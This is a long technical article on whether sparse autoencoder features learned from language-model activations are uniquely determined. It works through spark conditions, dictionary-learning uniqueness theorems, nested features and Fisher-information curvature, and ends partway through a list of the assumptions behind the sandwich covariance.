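# Whether Sparse Dictionary Features Are Uniquely Determined by the Data, and How to Check Without Ground Truth

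## Sparse dictionaries as estimates, and what it means for a feature to be determined

At each layer, a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers called the activation, a vector $x \in \mathbb{R}^d$. For a language model, the input is a token (a word or a piece of one), and the list might hold 768 numbers, or several thousand in a larger model. A single entry of $x$ rarely corresponds to anything a person can name, because the same entry is large for unrelated inputs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys one explanation, called superposition, in which the network represents more features than $x$ has dimensions, so the directions that represent them overlap.

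A sparse dictionary is an attempt to undo the overlap. It describes each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list,

$$x \approx Dz,$$

where the dictionary $D$ is a $d \times m$ matrix, usually with $m$ much larger than $d$. Its columns, the atoms, have unit length. The code $z \in \mathbb{R}^m$ holds the coefficients, nearly all of them zero. A feature is one atom together with its coefficient; feature $j$ fires on an input when $z_j \neq 0$, its firing rate $p_j$ is the share of inputs on which that happens, and the support $S$ is the set of features that fire together on one input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, give the token "Canada" as an illustration: its activation might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". The support would then have four members.

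With 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, $x = Dz$ has far more unknowns than equations even when $D$ is known. Here $D$ is unknown too, and only sparsity narrows the possible solutions, so the data may allow many sets of features rather than one. This matters in practice because people label these atoms one at a time and then use them to explain or steer a model. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that training runs that differ only in their random starting point often end with substantially different features.

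### The autoencoder and its loss

Most dictionaries of this kind come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the activations of a large one. It has an encoder, which computes the code, and a decoder, which holds the dictionary:

$$z = \sigma(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + b.$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero. In the simplest version it is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Gradient descent then adjusts $W_e$, $D$ and the two offsets to lower the loss

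$$\ell(x;\theta) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

with $\theta$ standing for all the adjustable numbers together. The first term measures how badly the SAE rebuilds the activation. The second, the sum of the absolute coefficients, makes dense codes expensive. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest coefficients. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, trained such SAEs on the language model Pythia-160M with 768-dimensional activations, 4,096 atoms and $k = 40$. Either way a person decides in advance how sparse the codes will be, through $\lambda$ or $k$.

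Classical dictionary learning has no encoder. It solves a separate optimisation problem to find the best code for each $x$, which is slow. An SAE computes its code in a single pass but may miss the best one.

### Training as estimation

The loss above concerns one activation. What training aims at is the population loss, the expectation over the whole distribution of activations, and what it can actually compute is an average over a sample:

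$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\ell(x;\theta), \qquad L_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i;\theta).$$

Statisticians call the minimiser of such an average an M-estimate. Least-squares and maximum-likelihood estimates are familiar examples, and a trained dictionary is roughly another.

Gribonval, Jenatton and colleagues (2013), in *Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning and other Matrix Factorizations*, bounded the effect of learning from a finite sample in the classical version of the problem. Let $D^*$ minimise the population loss and let $\hat{D}_n$ minimise the average loss over $n$ samples. Under mild conditions on the data and the penalty, with high probability, the two losses differ by at most $\eta_n$ for all admissible dictionaries at once, where $\eta_n$ shrinks like $\sqrt{\log n / n}$. The population loss of $\hat{D}_n$ is therefore at most $2\eta_n$ above that of $D^*$.

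This guarantee bounds the loss of $\hat{D}_n$, but not its distance from $D^*$. If a very different dictionary has a population loss within $2\eta_n$ of the best, it could be the sample minimiser without violating the bound. Inferring a small distance between dictionaries from a small difference in loss requires knowing how steeply the loss rises around $D^*$, which the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) and the Fisher information measure.

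Training also may not reach $\hat{D}_n$, because the loss is not convex and gradient descent can stop elsewhere. The trained dictionary therefore differs from the population minimiser for two reasons, the finite sample and the imperfect optimiser. Whether the population minimiser is the right target is a separate question.

### Harmless ambiguities, and a harmful one

Strictly speaking, no dictionary is ever the only minimiser. Swap two atoms, swap their coefficients, and nothing has changed; *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats the order of the columns as arbitrary. Doubling an atom while halving its coefficient also leaves $Dz$ alone. For any permutation matrix $P$ and any invertible diagonal matrix $\Lambda$,

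$$Dz = (DP\Lambda)(\Lambda^{-1}P^\top z).$$

The unit-length convention fixes the scale. An $\ell_1$ penalty requires some such convention, because otherwise training could lengthen the atoms and shrink the coefficients to match, lowering the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

If coefficients can be negative, an atom and its opposite are interchangeable. ReLU encoders produce no negative coefficients, so an atom's sign matters, and two opposite atoms are separate features that fire on different inputs. Nelson and colleagues cite work by Zhu and co-authors in which trained SAEs often contained both an atom and its near-opposite. Song and colleagues compare dictionaries by the absolute value of the cosine between atoms, which would count such a pair as a match and is therefore slightly too lenient when no coefficients are negative.

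Nobody reading features needs to worry about order or scale, and a dictionary counts as identifiable when the data distribution and the fitting criterion fix everything else. The simplest case in which they do not is a linear autoencoder with no sparsity at all, which Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) use in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* to separate good reconstruction from useful features. Let the decoder $W$ have $k$ orthonormal columns, so that $z = W^\top x$ and $\hat{x} = WW^\top x$. Now take any $k \times k$ orthogonal matrix $Q$ and replace $W$ by $W' = WQ$. Then

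$$W'W'^\top = WQQ^\top W^\top = WW^\top, \qquad z' = Q^\top z.$$

The reconstructions and the loss are exactly the same as before, but the coefficients are all different. With two columns and a turn of 45 degrees, an input whose code was $(1, 0)$ now has the code $(0.71, -0.71)$, so a feature that fired alone has become two features firing together. Someone labeling the columns of $W$ will write a different list from someone labeling the columns of $WQ$, and no measurement of reconstruction can show which list is better. Gupte and colleagues point out that a linear classifier that reads the whole code can't show this either, because it can absorb the rotation into its weights. Without the orthonormality requirement, as in *Complex-Valued Autoencoders* (2011), the freedom extends to every invertible change of coordinates $C$, because $AB = (AC)(C^{-1}B)$.

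How much of the freedom remains depends on the criterion. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019) finds that an $\ell_2$ penalty of equal strength on every coordinate determines the code only up to an orthogonal transformation. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020) gives each coordinate its own penalty strength, which leaves only permutations and reflections. A unique answer can therefore result from changing the penalty while the data stay the same, which is a reason not to read too much into uniqueness by itself.

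Sparsity breaks the symmetry. In the 45-degree example, rotating the columns raises the $\ell_1$ norm of the code from 1 to 1.41, so the penalised loss is lower for the original columns. This works only because the feature fired alone. If the codes had been spread evenly around the circle, the average penalty would have been the same at every angle.

### Uniqueness, repeatability, correctness

Suppose now that the network does have features of its own, so that activations follow $x = D^\circ z^\circ + \epsilon$ with a true dictionary $D^\circ$, sparse true codes and some noise, the model that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) sets out. Three different claims are then easy to run together:

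- Uniqueness: the population loss has one minimiser, apart from the harmless ambiguities.
- Repeatability: training arrives at the same solution each time, from a new seed or a new sample.
- Correctness: that solution is the network's own set of features, $D^\circ$.

A dictionary can be unique and repeatable without being correct, and two features are enough to show this. Let $a$ and $b$ be orthogonal unit directions for "animal" and "dog". Half the activations are $a$ and the other half are $a + b$, so $b$ fires only when $a$ does. We then fit a dictionary of two atoms with an $\ell_1$ penalty.

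The true dictionary $\{a, b\}$ reconstructs every input perfectly, with a penalty proportional to 1 on the plain animals and 2 on the dogs. The dictionary $\{a, (a+b)/\sqrt{2}\}$ also reconstructs every input perfectly, but it uses a single coefficient per input and its penalties are proportional to 1 and 1.41. No dictionary can do better because, by the triangle inequality, unit atoms cannot reconstruct a vector of length $r$ from coefficients whose absolute values add up to less than $r$. The sum equals $r$ only if every atom used lies along that vector, so the merged dictionary is the unique minimiser. The same argument holds when the loss trades a little reconstruction error for a smaller penalty, and a ReLU encoder can produce exactly these codes. Every run that reaches the minimum returns the same two atoms, so the runs agree perfectly even though none has found $b$. *A Dominant Diffuse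 Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports a proof by Lionel Levine of the same outcome: for a population of two features, one nested in the other, the optimal dictionary places one atom on the parent and one on the joint direction.

However, the same activations would arise in a network whose own features were $a$ and $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$, never firing together, and for that network the merged dictionary would be correct. We cannot tell the two cases apart from the activations alone; we would have to look at what later layers do with each direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* makes the related point that a feature can help reconstruct activations without being a causally meaningful unit.

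The failure also occurs without nesting. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a toy model with five orthogonal features in 20 dimensions, two of them firing on an average input, and made one feature positively correlated with the other four. They then trained an SAE that allowed only 1.8 features per input on average, starting it at the true dictionary to rule out a bad starting point as the cause. Training moved the SAE away from the true dictionary, and the atoms for the other four features each took on a piece of the feature they were correlated with. In a larger model with 50 features, where 11 fire on average, an SAE limited to 5 reached a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features under the same limit. They also prove that when the limit is too low, the true dictionary is not a local minimum. Their theorems do not show that the wrong dictionary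 is unique, so the result is weaker than the two-feature example on that point, but the setup is much closer to how people train SAEs.

Uniqueness can also fail. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, analyse a loss that measures only reconstruction error and leaves sparsity to the function $\sigma$. When the SAE has more atoms than there are true features, the equations for zero loss have many solutions, and some of these recover no true features. The result relies on an approximation for very sparse data, in which every input that contributes non-negligibly to the loss contains a single feature. Adding a penalty on the coefficients would rule out some of the solutions.

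### Why two trained dictionaries disagree

When two runs return different dictionaries, the cause is one or more of the following.

- Flat directions in the loss: the dictionary can slide some distance at little or no cost, as in the rotation example.
- Separate minima: two distinct solutions have higher loss between them, and each run stops in the one it happens to reach.
- Too little data: the two samples differ, most of all for rare features (at a firing rate of one in 100,000, ten million tokens contain about a hundred examples).
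- Unfinished optimisation: both runs were heading for the same place and someone stopped them early.

Tang and colleagues give a small example of a run getting stuck. Two orthogonal features need two atoms, but one decoder column sits at $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and represents both features, while the other never fires. The loss is 1 and the best achievable loss is 0, but no small change to the encoder alone, or to the decoder alone, reduces it.

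More data helps with sampling error and more training steps help with an early stop, but neither removes a truly flat direction. Close agreement between two runs on the same sample doesn't rule out sampling error, because both runs minimise the same sample average and can both be wrong about a feature for which the sample was too small.

### No truth to compare against

If the true dictionary $D^\circ$ were known, checking a learned dictionary would need little theory. One could match each true feature to its nearest learned atom and count the misses. For a trained language model, nobody knows $D^\circ$, and its existence is itself a hypothesis.

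Low reconstruction error does not show that an SAE has found the true features. Plascencia generated activations in 64 dimensions from 256 known features and fitted 200 SAEs, 20 seeds in each of ten settings. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, and the final losses within each setting agreed to three decimal places, but no fit recovered the dictionary. A typical true feature had a cosine of about 0.5 to 0.7 with its nearest atom, below the 0.95 threshold for recovery, and the codes were at least ten times too dense. In the setting with the best typical cosine, doubling the training steps raised it only from 0.727 to 0.729, so undertraining was not the problem in that setting. This is a single preprint that used one fixed draw of the true dictionary and the plainest kind of SAE. Other designs may do better, but one counterexample is enough to show that SAEs can repeatedly reach a low loss without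 recovering the true features.

Nelson and colleagues accordingly define identifiability without any reference to truth. Two SAEs trained independently on unlimited data from the same distribution must have dictionaries $D, D'$ and codes $z, z'$ that satisfy

$$\|D - D'\Pi^\top\| \le \epsilon_D, \qquad \|z - \Pi z'\|_2 \le \epsilon_z$$

for some signed permutation $\Pi$ and small tolerances. Unlimited data is an idealisation, but the comparison between runs is something a researcher can carry out on a real model.

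Comparing two learned dictionaries can show that at least one is wrong, but not that either is right. If both lie within $\epsilon$ of $D^\circ$ after matching, they lie within $2\epsilon$ of each other. So if they are further apart than that, at least one is more than $\epsilon$ from $D^\circ$, though the comparison doesn't show which. A single run may still be right, but a method whose runs disagree this much does not reliably recover $D^\circ$. The same reasoning applies to each atom, so we can distrust some features in a dictionary and keep the rest.

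The converse fails because agreement between runs measures the variance of an estimate, not its bias. Two runs share the loss, the sparsity setting, the form of the encoder and usually the data, so an error caused by any of these can appear in both dictionaries.

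## When the data allow only one dictionary

Proofs exist that only one dictionary fits the data in an idealised version of the problem. In this version, every activation is $x = Dz$ with no noise, and the code $z$ is $k$-sparse, meaning it has at most $k$ non-zero coefficients. A rival dictionary must also reconstruct every activation exactly from $k$-sparse codes. The limit of $k$ coefficients replaces the $\ell_1$ penalty, so the closest practical counterpart is a TopK SAE. Real SAEs satisfy some premises of these proofs and violate others.

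### One code for a known dictionary

Suppose first that we already have $D$ and only the code is in question. If two $k$-sparse codes $z$ and $z'$ give the same activation, then

$$D(z - z') = 0.$$

Suppose two $k$-sparse codes $z$ and $z'$ give the same activation, so $Dz = Dz'$. Their difference $z - z'$ has at most $2k$ non-zero entries, so unless the codes are equal, these entries are the coefficients of a linear dependency among at most $2k$ atoms. The spark of $D$ is the size of the smallest linearly dependent set of atoms. When the spark is greater than $2k$, no such dependency exists, so every activation has at most one $k$-sparse code.

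The condition is also necessary if coefficients can have either sign, as Song and colleagues show. If a dependency $h$ has at most $2k$ non-zero entries, we can split them into two groups of at most $k$ and put one group in a code $f$ and the other, with its signs reversed, in a code $f'$. Then $h = f - f'$ and $Df = Df'$, so one activation has two codes.

In the plane, for example, the atoms $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.71, 0.71)$ are independent in pairs but dependent as a set of three, so the spark is 3. That is enough to guarantee a unique code for $k = 1$ but not for $k = 2$, because we can write the activation $(1,1)$ with the first two atoms or with the third alone.

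Any $d+1$ vectors in $d$ dimensions are linearly dependent, so the spark of an overcomplete dictionary, one with more atoms than dimensions, is at most $d+1$. The condition can therefore hold only if $k$ is at most $d/2$. The SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained, with 768 dimensions and $k = 40$, are well inside this limit. When $d \ge 2k$, a matrix with random continuous entries satisfies the condition with probability one. Trained atoms are not random, however, and testing every set of 80 atoms out of 4,096 would take about $6 \times 10^{169}$ tests. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) point out in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* that deciding whether a matrix satisfies the condition is NP-hard, so a general shortcut is unlikely.

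Spark also doesn't measure how close a set of atoms is to being dependent. Two atoms with a cosine of $-0.99$ are independent, but if both fire with coefficient 1, their sum has length 0.14, compared with 1.41 for orthogonal atoms. A small error in the activation can then cause an error ten times as large in the code. Conditions such as the restricted isometry property exclude these near-dependencies.

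### An unknown dictionary

When $D$ is unknown, an alternative dictionary can differ in both its atoms and its codes. For $k = 1$, its atoms must still lie on the same lines, because every activation lies along a single atom, and activations on $m$ different lines therefore require $m$ atoms, one on each line. For larger $k$, an activation lies in the subspace that its $k$ atoms span, and we need several activations with the same support to determine that subspace.

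Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that enough such activations determine the atoms as well. For any $k < m$ there is a list of

$$N = k\binom{m}{k}^2$$

codes with the following property: for every dictionary $D$ whose spark is greater than $2k$, the activations $Dz_1, \dots, Dz_N$ have only one $k$-sparse dictionary with $m$ atoms, apart from order and scale. The binomial coefficient is the number of possible supports of size $k$. The list contains $k\binom{m}{k}$ codes on each support, with values chosen so that any $k$ codes on the same support are linearly independent. The proof does not assume that the rival satisfies the spark condition.

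For $m = 4$ and $k = 2$, there are six pairs of atoms, so the list has $2 \times 6^2 = 72$ codes, 12 for each pair.

1. Each pair of original atoms spans a plane, and the plane contains 12 activations, no two of them parallel.
2. The rival dictionary also has only six pairs. At least two of the 12 activations must therefore use the same rival pair. Two non-parallel vectors determine a plane, so this rival pair spans the same plane as the original pair.
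3. The planes of $\{d_1, d_2\}$ and $\{d_1, d_3\}$ meet only in the line through $d_1$. The rival pairs that span these two planes must share an atom. Otherwise all four rival atoms would lie in the three-dimensional span of $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$, and the rival could not reconstruct activations that involve $d_4$.
4. The shared rival atom lies in both planes, so it lies along $d_1$. The same argument fixes the other three atoms.

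In this toy case the spark condition makes all four atoms independent, so the dictionary isn't overcomplete. Hillar and Sommer use induction on $k$ to cover the overcomplete case.

For $m = 4096$ and $k = 40$ there are about $3 \times 10^{96}$ supports, and $N$ is about $4 \times 10^{194}$. Fewer activations are enough if the codes are random. With $k+1$ random codes on each support, a given dictionary is unique with probability one. This requires 18 activations in the toy case and about $10^{98}$ in the larger one. For comparison, Song and colleagues trained their SAEs on 500 million tokens. These counts are sufficient rather than necessary, and Hillar and Sommer cite computer experiments in which less data was enough.

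The random-draw count is easy to reach on a small problem. Song and colleagues generated 50,000 activations in eight dimensions from 16 atoms with $k = 3$. Each of the 560 possible supports occurred about 89 times, while the theorem requires only four. A TopK SAE with the correct number of atoms and the correct $k$ learned atoms that, after matching, had an average absolute cosine of 0.97 with the true ones. The theorem does not cover training, so this result is useful evidence that gradient descent can come close to the unique solution when there is one.

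### Fewer supports, and some error

Text will never contain most of the $10^{96}$ combinations, but Garfinkle and Hillar prove that uniqueness does not require all of them. It is enough that, for every feature $j$, the supports containing $j$ have no other member in common. They call this condition the singleton intersection property. Step 3 of the toy proof relied on it, since 1 is the only common member of $\{1,2\}$ and $\{1,3\}$.

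A small set of supports can satisfy this requirement. For example, if 4,096 features are arranged in a $64 \times 64$ grid and each row and each column is a support, then $k = 64$. Each feature is the only common member of its row and its column, so 128 supports isolate all 4,096 features. For other values of $k$, one can arrange the $m$ features in a circle and use the $m$ runs of $k$ consecutive features as supports.

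The spark condition becomes weaker too, because atoms need to be independent only within the union of any two supports that occur in the data. Garfinkle and Hillar give an example with six atoms in five dimensions: the five coordinate axes and the sum of the first, third and fifth. Those three axes and their sum are four dependent atoms, so the spark is too small for $k = 2$. But if only neighbouring pairs of atoms fire, no two supports together contain all four, and the data still determine the dictionary.

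The number of activations per support remains enormous. Even if the original codes use few supports, a rival could spread its own codes over all $\binom{m}{k}$ supports, and the counting argument in step 2 has to allow for this. With the circular arrangement the theorem needs

$$m(k-1)\binom{m}{k} + m$$

activations, which is 28 in the toy case and about $5 \times 10^{101}$ for $m = 4096$ and $k = 40$. If the rival also uses only a polynomial number of supports, a polynomial number of activations is enough. Garfinkle and Hillar report simulations on small problems in which the counting step almost always succeeded with a small fraction of the guaranteed number.

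They also allow for error. Suppose a rival $D'$ with the same number of atoms satisfies $\|Dz_i - D'z'_i\|_2 \le \varepsilon$ on every activation. If $\varepsilon$ is below a threshold, then after reordering and rescaling, every rival atom is within $C\varepsilon$ of an original one. The constant $C$ depends on the dictionary, the supports and the codes, and it is not small even in a favourable toy case. With four orthogonal atoms, four neighbouring pairs as supports, and seven unit-length codes spaced evenly in each plane, their formula gives $C \approx 13.5$ and a threshold of about 0.05. The bound gets weaker for larger $k$, because the proof uses far more codes in each subspace and some of them are nearly linearly dependent. The bound also depends on the largest error over all the activations it uses, whereas SAE training minimises the average error.

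### Rivals with more or fewer atoms

Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so restricting rival dictionaries to exactly $m$ atoms is artificial. Garfinkle and Hillar's result partly covers larger rivals. If every feature belongs to $r$ supports, each surplus atom in the rival removes at most $r - 1$ of the original atoms from the guarantee. In the grid, $r = 2$, so a rival with 100 surplus atoms contains at least 3,996 of the original 4,096. In the circular arrangement with $k = 40$, each feature belongs to 40 supports, and 105 surplus atoms reduce the guarantee to one atom.

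Surplus atoms also cause problems in practice. When Song and colleagues gave a TopK SAE 160 atoms for 80 true features, the average match with the true features was 0.95, but the match between runs was only 0.77. They attribute the gap to true features that several learned atoms fit about equally well, so the selection differs between runs.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves a theorem about smaller rivals. The theorem assumes unit-length atoms and non-negative codes. Both dictionaries must also satisfy a lower restricted isometry property, meaning that for some fixed $\gamma > 0$, $\|Dv\|_2 \ge \gamma\|v\|_2$ for every $v$ with at most $2k$ non-zero entries (for the rival, twice its own sparsity). This is the spark condition with a margin. Finally, the codes must be rich, in the sense that for every set of $k$ features, the codes that use only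 those features do not all fit into finitely many subspaces of dimension less than $k$.

Under these assumptions, Theorem 1 restricts every exact rival with $m'$ atoms and $k'$-sparse codes:

- $k'$ is at least $k$.
- If $m' = m$ and $k' = k$, the rival is the original dictionary in a different order.
- If $m' < m$, then $k' \ge 2k$.

So a rival dictionary with even one atom fewer than a dictionary with $k = 40$ must use at least 80 features on some input. This bound applies to the worst input, and the average number of features could rise much less.

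For $k = 1$ the third claim is immediate, since $m - 1$ atoms cover only $m - 1$ lines and some activation then needs two of them. For larger $k$, Peng and colleagues assume $k' < 2k$ and show that the rival cannot be smaller. Richness implies that any $k$ original atoms lie in the span of some $k'$ rival atoms. Each original atom therefore has a $k'$-sparse code in the rival dictionary, and we link it to the rival atoms in that code. Any set of up to $2k$ original atoms is independent, so it is linked to at least as many rival atoms. Any set of up to $k$ original atoms is linked to at most $k' \le 2k - 1$ rival atoms. The new step is to prove from these two facts that a set of original atoms of any size is linked to at least as many rival atoms. By Hall's marriage theorem, a standard result on matchings, we can then pair every original atom with a rival atom of its own, so $m' \ge m$. Peng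 and colleagues also provide a version of their proofs verified by the Lean proof assistant.

A second result of theirs gives a stronger bound when the rival is much smaller. For almost every dictionary, and $m' > d$,

$$k' \ge 1 + (d-1)\,\frac{m - m'}{m}.$$

With $d = 768$ and $m = 4096$, a rival with a quarter fewer atoms would need at least 193 features on some input.

These results do not rule out larger alternative dictionaries. Adding an atom that never fires can produce another exact dictionary with the same $k$, and Theorem 1 does not cover alternatives with at least $m$ atoms and denser codes.

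### Features that fire only together

No amount of data can separate two features that always fire together in a fixed proportion. If $z_2 = c z_1$ on every input, then

$$z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 = z_1 (d_1 + c\,d_2).$$

Only the direction $d_1 + c\,d_2$ appears in the data. A single atom along it reconstructs everything, and so does any other pair of vectors with the same weighted sum. Peng and colleagues compare this to someone who looks out of the window every day at a tree by a sidewalk. That person could manage with the word "sidewalktree", which would become awkward only once a tree appeared without a sidewalk.

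If the proportion varies from input to input, the data determine the plane spanned by $d_1$ and $d_2$. But if coefficients can be negative, any two independent directions in that plane reconstruct the same activations with the same number of coefficients.

Dependence in one direction is also enough to break uniqueness. Let feature 2, the child, fire only when feature 1, the parent, fires. For any number $\lambda$,

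$$z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 = (z_1 + \lambda z_2)\,d_1 + z_2\,(d_2 - \lambda d_1).$$

For $\lambda \ge 0$ and non-negative codes, both sides use the same features on the same inputs, so we can't choose between them by reconstruction or by the number of coefficients. With orthogonal atoms, $\lambda = 1$ rotates the child's atom by 45 degrees. Peng and colleagues note that each feature still fires on the same inputs in all the alternatives. We could therefore label both features correctly from those inputs and still steer the model in the wrong direction with the child's atom.

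The earlier example of "animal" and "dog" corresponds to $\lambda = -1$. The child's atom becomes $a + b$, and the parent's coefficient on the dogs drops from 1 to 0, so this rival dictionary uses fewer nonzero coefficients than the original.

The singleton intersection property excludes all of these cases. If feature 1 fires whenever feature 2 does, every support that contains 2 also contains 1, so no intersection of supports contains only feature 2.

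### Zero error in a TopK SAE

Song and colleagues argue that a TopK SAE can satisfy the spark condition as a by-product of successful training. Let $E$ be the encoder, which always outputs a $k$-sparse code. They make two assumptions:

- Zero error: $D\,E(x) = x$ for every activation $x$ in the training set.
- Reachability: every $k$-sparse code $f$ is the output $E(x)$ for some $x$ in the training set.

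Let $f$ be any $k$-sparse code and $x$ the activation that produces it, so $E(x) = f$. Zero error implies $Df = D\,E(x) = x$, so encoding $Df$ returns the original code, $E(Df) = f$. If the spark were $2k$ or less, two different $k$-sparse codes $f$ and $f'$ would satisfy $Df = Df'$, and the encoder would have to return both for the same input, which is impossible.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify reachability on a finite dataset. In fact, no finite dataset satisfies it, because there are infinitely many $k$-sparse codes and only finitely many activations.

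Even with unlimited data, the argument would fail for a standard one-layer encoder. Leaving the offsets aside, the encoder computes $W_e D f$ and then keeps the $k$ largest entries. For it to return every code $f$ on a support $S$ unchanged, the block of the $m \times m$ matrix $W_e D$ with rows and columns in $S$ must be the identity. If $k \ge 2$, every pair of features belongs to some support of size $k$, so all of $W_e D$ must be the identity, which has rank $m$. But $W_e D$ is the product of an $m \times d$ matrix and a $d \times m$ matrix, so its rank is at most $d$. An overcomplete dictionary has $m > d$, so the two assumptions contradict each other. The offsets do not change this, because they would have to cancel.

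If we require reachability only for the codes that occur, the argument shows only that no two of those codes decode to the same activation, which is much weaker than a spark above $2k$. Trained dictionaries may well satisfy the spark condition, as almost all matrices of their shape do, but zero training error doesn't prove that they do.

### What can be checked on a trained SAE

Exact reconstruction is the easiest premise to check, and SAEs trained on language models do not meet it. We usually can't determine whether their error is small enough for Garfinkle and Hillar's stability bound to apply, because we have no efficient general method for computing the bound's constant. The theorems also assume low error, and Hillar and Sommer leave open when a learning algorithm will find an exact solution.

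Researchers can measure how sparse the learned codes are, but no measurement on the activations directly shows how many of the network's own features fired. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that setting $k$ too small can drive an SAE away from the true dictionary. Garfinkle and Hillar partly remove the need to fix $k$. With more data, their guarantee also covers the dictionary that minimises the total number of non-zero coefficients, though it still assumes that the original codes are $k$-sparse.

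The full richness condition fails on real data. A dataset of 500 million tokens contains at most 500 million different supports, and some combinations can never occur. For example, no token starts with both C and D. The singleton intersection property is a more realistic target, and we can check it by counting. For each pair of learned features $i$ and $j$, we compute the share of inputs activating $j$ that also activate $i$. If the share is 100% for some $i$, the supports do not isolate $j$. With 4,096 features this takes about 17 million counts. When $j$ is rare, a share of 100% can arise by chance. If $j$ fires on only ten inputs, an unrelated feature that fires on half of all inputs has about a one in a thousand chance of firing on all ten.

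This test is likely to be hard for real dictionaries to pass. Peng and colleagues used correlations between features to identify 114,762 parent–child pairs in an SAE with 131,072 atoms, trained on the outputs of a text-embedding model. The pairs include a chain from "Food" to "Potatoes" to "Hash browns". The less often a child fires without its parent, the fewer inputs could determine its direction.

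Passing the test would show that the learned dictionary is unique, but not that its features are the network's own. Garfinkle and Hillar observe that if a proposed dictionary and its codes satisfy the premises, the theorem guarantees that the solution is unique, and this requires no ground truth. But the merged dictionary $\{a, (a+b)/\sqrt{2}\}$ for "animal" and "dog" passes the test, because each of its features fires alone. With $k = 1$, it is the only dictionary with two atoms that fits the data, and two activations are enough to prove this, whether or not the network's own features are $a$ and $b$. No count can reveal that two of the network's features always fire together in a fixed proportion either, because a single feature would produce the same activations.

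## Fisher information and the Hessian with the codes held fixed

The uniqueness theorems give a yes-or-no answer, but under premises that trained SAEs do not meet. A more modest approach is to measure how steeply the loss rises around a single solution. If it rises steeply in every direction, no other dictionary nearby fits almost as well, although a more distant one might. The bound of Gribonval and colleagues does not account for this steepness.

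### Local identification

Let a probability model give the data the density $f(x;\theta)$. Two parameter values are observationally equivalent if they give the same density for every $x$. A value $\theta_0$ is globally identifiable if no other value is equivalent to it, and locally identifiable if no other value in some small neighbourhood is. The Fisher information matrix is

$$\mathcal{I}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[s s^\top], \qquad s = \nabla_\theta \log f(x;\theta).$$

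Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in their New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics entry *identification*, describe the Fisher information matrix $\mathcal{I}$ as a measure of how sensitive the distribution is to small changes in the parameter. For a unit vector $v$, $v^\top \mathcal{I} v$ is the mean squared slope of the log density along $v$. If it is zero, a small step along $v$ leaves the distribution unchanged to first order. If an eigenvalue is small but positive, the distribution changes along that eigenvector, but so little that only a large sample could reveal the change.

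Rothenberg (1971), in *Identification in Parametric Models*, proved that local identifiability is equivalent to a nonsingular information matrix $\mathcal{I}(\theta)$, under weak regularity conditions. The usual conditions on the model are that the parameter space is open, the set of possible $x$ does not depend on $\theta$, the density is continuously differentiable in $\theta$, and $\mathcal{I}(\theta)$ exists and is continuous. A set of notes on the paper, titled *Rothenberg (1971)*, also gives the condition that $\theta_0$ is a regular point, meaning that the rank of $\mathcal{I}$ is constant in a neighbourhood of $\theta_0$.

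A nonsingular matrix satisfies this last condition automatically, because small changes cannot make it singular, so the condition matters only when the matrix is singular. Suppose $x$ is normal with mean $\theta^3$ and variance 1. The information is $9\theta^4$, which is zero at $\theta = 0$, yet no other value of $\theta$ gives the same distribution. A singular matrix at an isolated point is therefore a warning sign, but it does not prove that the parameter is unidentifiable. Estimation is still very slow at such a point. The sample mean determines $\theta^3$ to within about $1/\sqrt{n}$ and hence $\theta$ to within about $n^{-1/6}$, so a million observations leave an error of about 0.1 instead of the usual 0.001.

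A similar condition applies to an SAE's loss, even though that loss is not a log-likelihood. *Local Identification of Nonparametric and Semiparametric Models* (Chen, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2014) restates the classical version for models defined by a set of equations. If the equations are differentiable at the true parameter and their derivative matrix has full rank there, the parameter is locally identified. For an M-estimate, the equations set the expected gradient to zero, and their derivative is the Hessian. A nonsingular Hessian is therefore enough to rule out other solutions arbitrarily close by.

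### From curvature to standard errors

The Hessian also determines how much an estimate varies from sample to sample. Let $\theta^*$ minimise the population loss and $\hat\theta$ the average loss over $n$ inputs. Write $H$ for the Hessian at $\theta^*$ and $G$ for the covariance of the gradient on a single input. The sample gradient is zero at $\hat\theta$, so a first-order expansion gives

$$0 = \nabla L_n(\hat\theta) \approx \nabla L_n(\theta^*) + H(\hat\theta - \theta^*).$$

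We can solve this for the error, $\hat\theta - \theta^* \approx -H^{-1}\nabla L_n(\theta^*)$. The gradient on the right is an average of $n$ independent terms with mean zero, so its covariance is $G/n$, and

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{n} H^{-1} G H^{-1}.$$

This is the sandwich covariance. A small eigenvalue of $H$ becomes a large one in $H^{-1}$, so an estimate usually varies most along the directions in which the loss is flattest. The approximation needs several conditions:

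- $\theta^*$ is the only minimiser nearby and not on the edge of the parameter space, and $\hat\theta$ converges to it.
- The inputs are independent, or $G$ allows for their dependence.
- The gradient has finite variance, and the loss is smooth enough near $\theta^*$ for the expansion.
- $H$ is nonsingular.
- The number of parameters stays fixed while $n$ grows.

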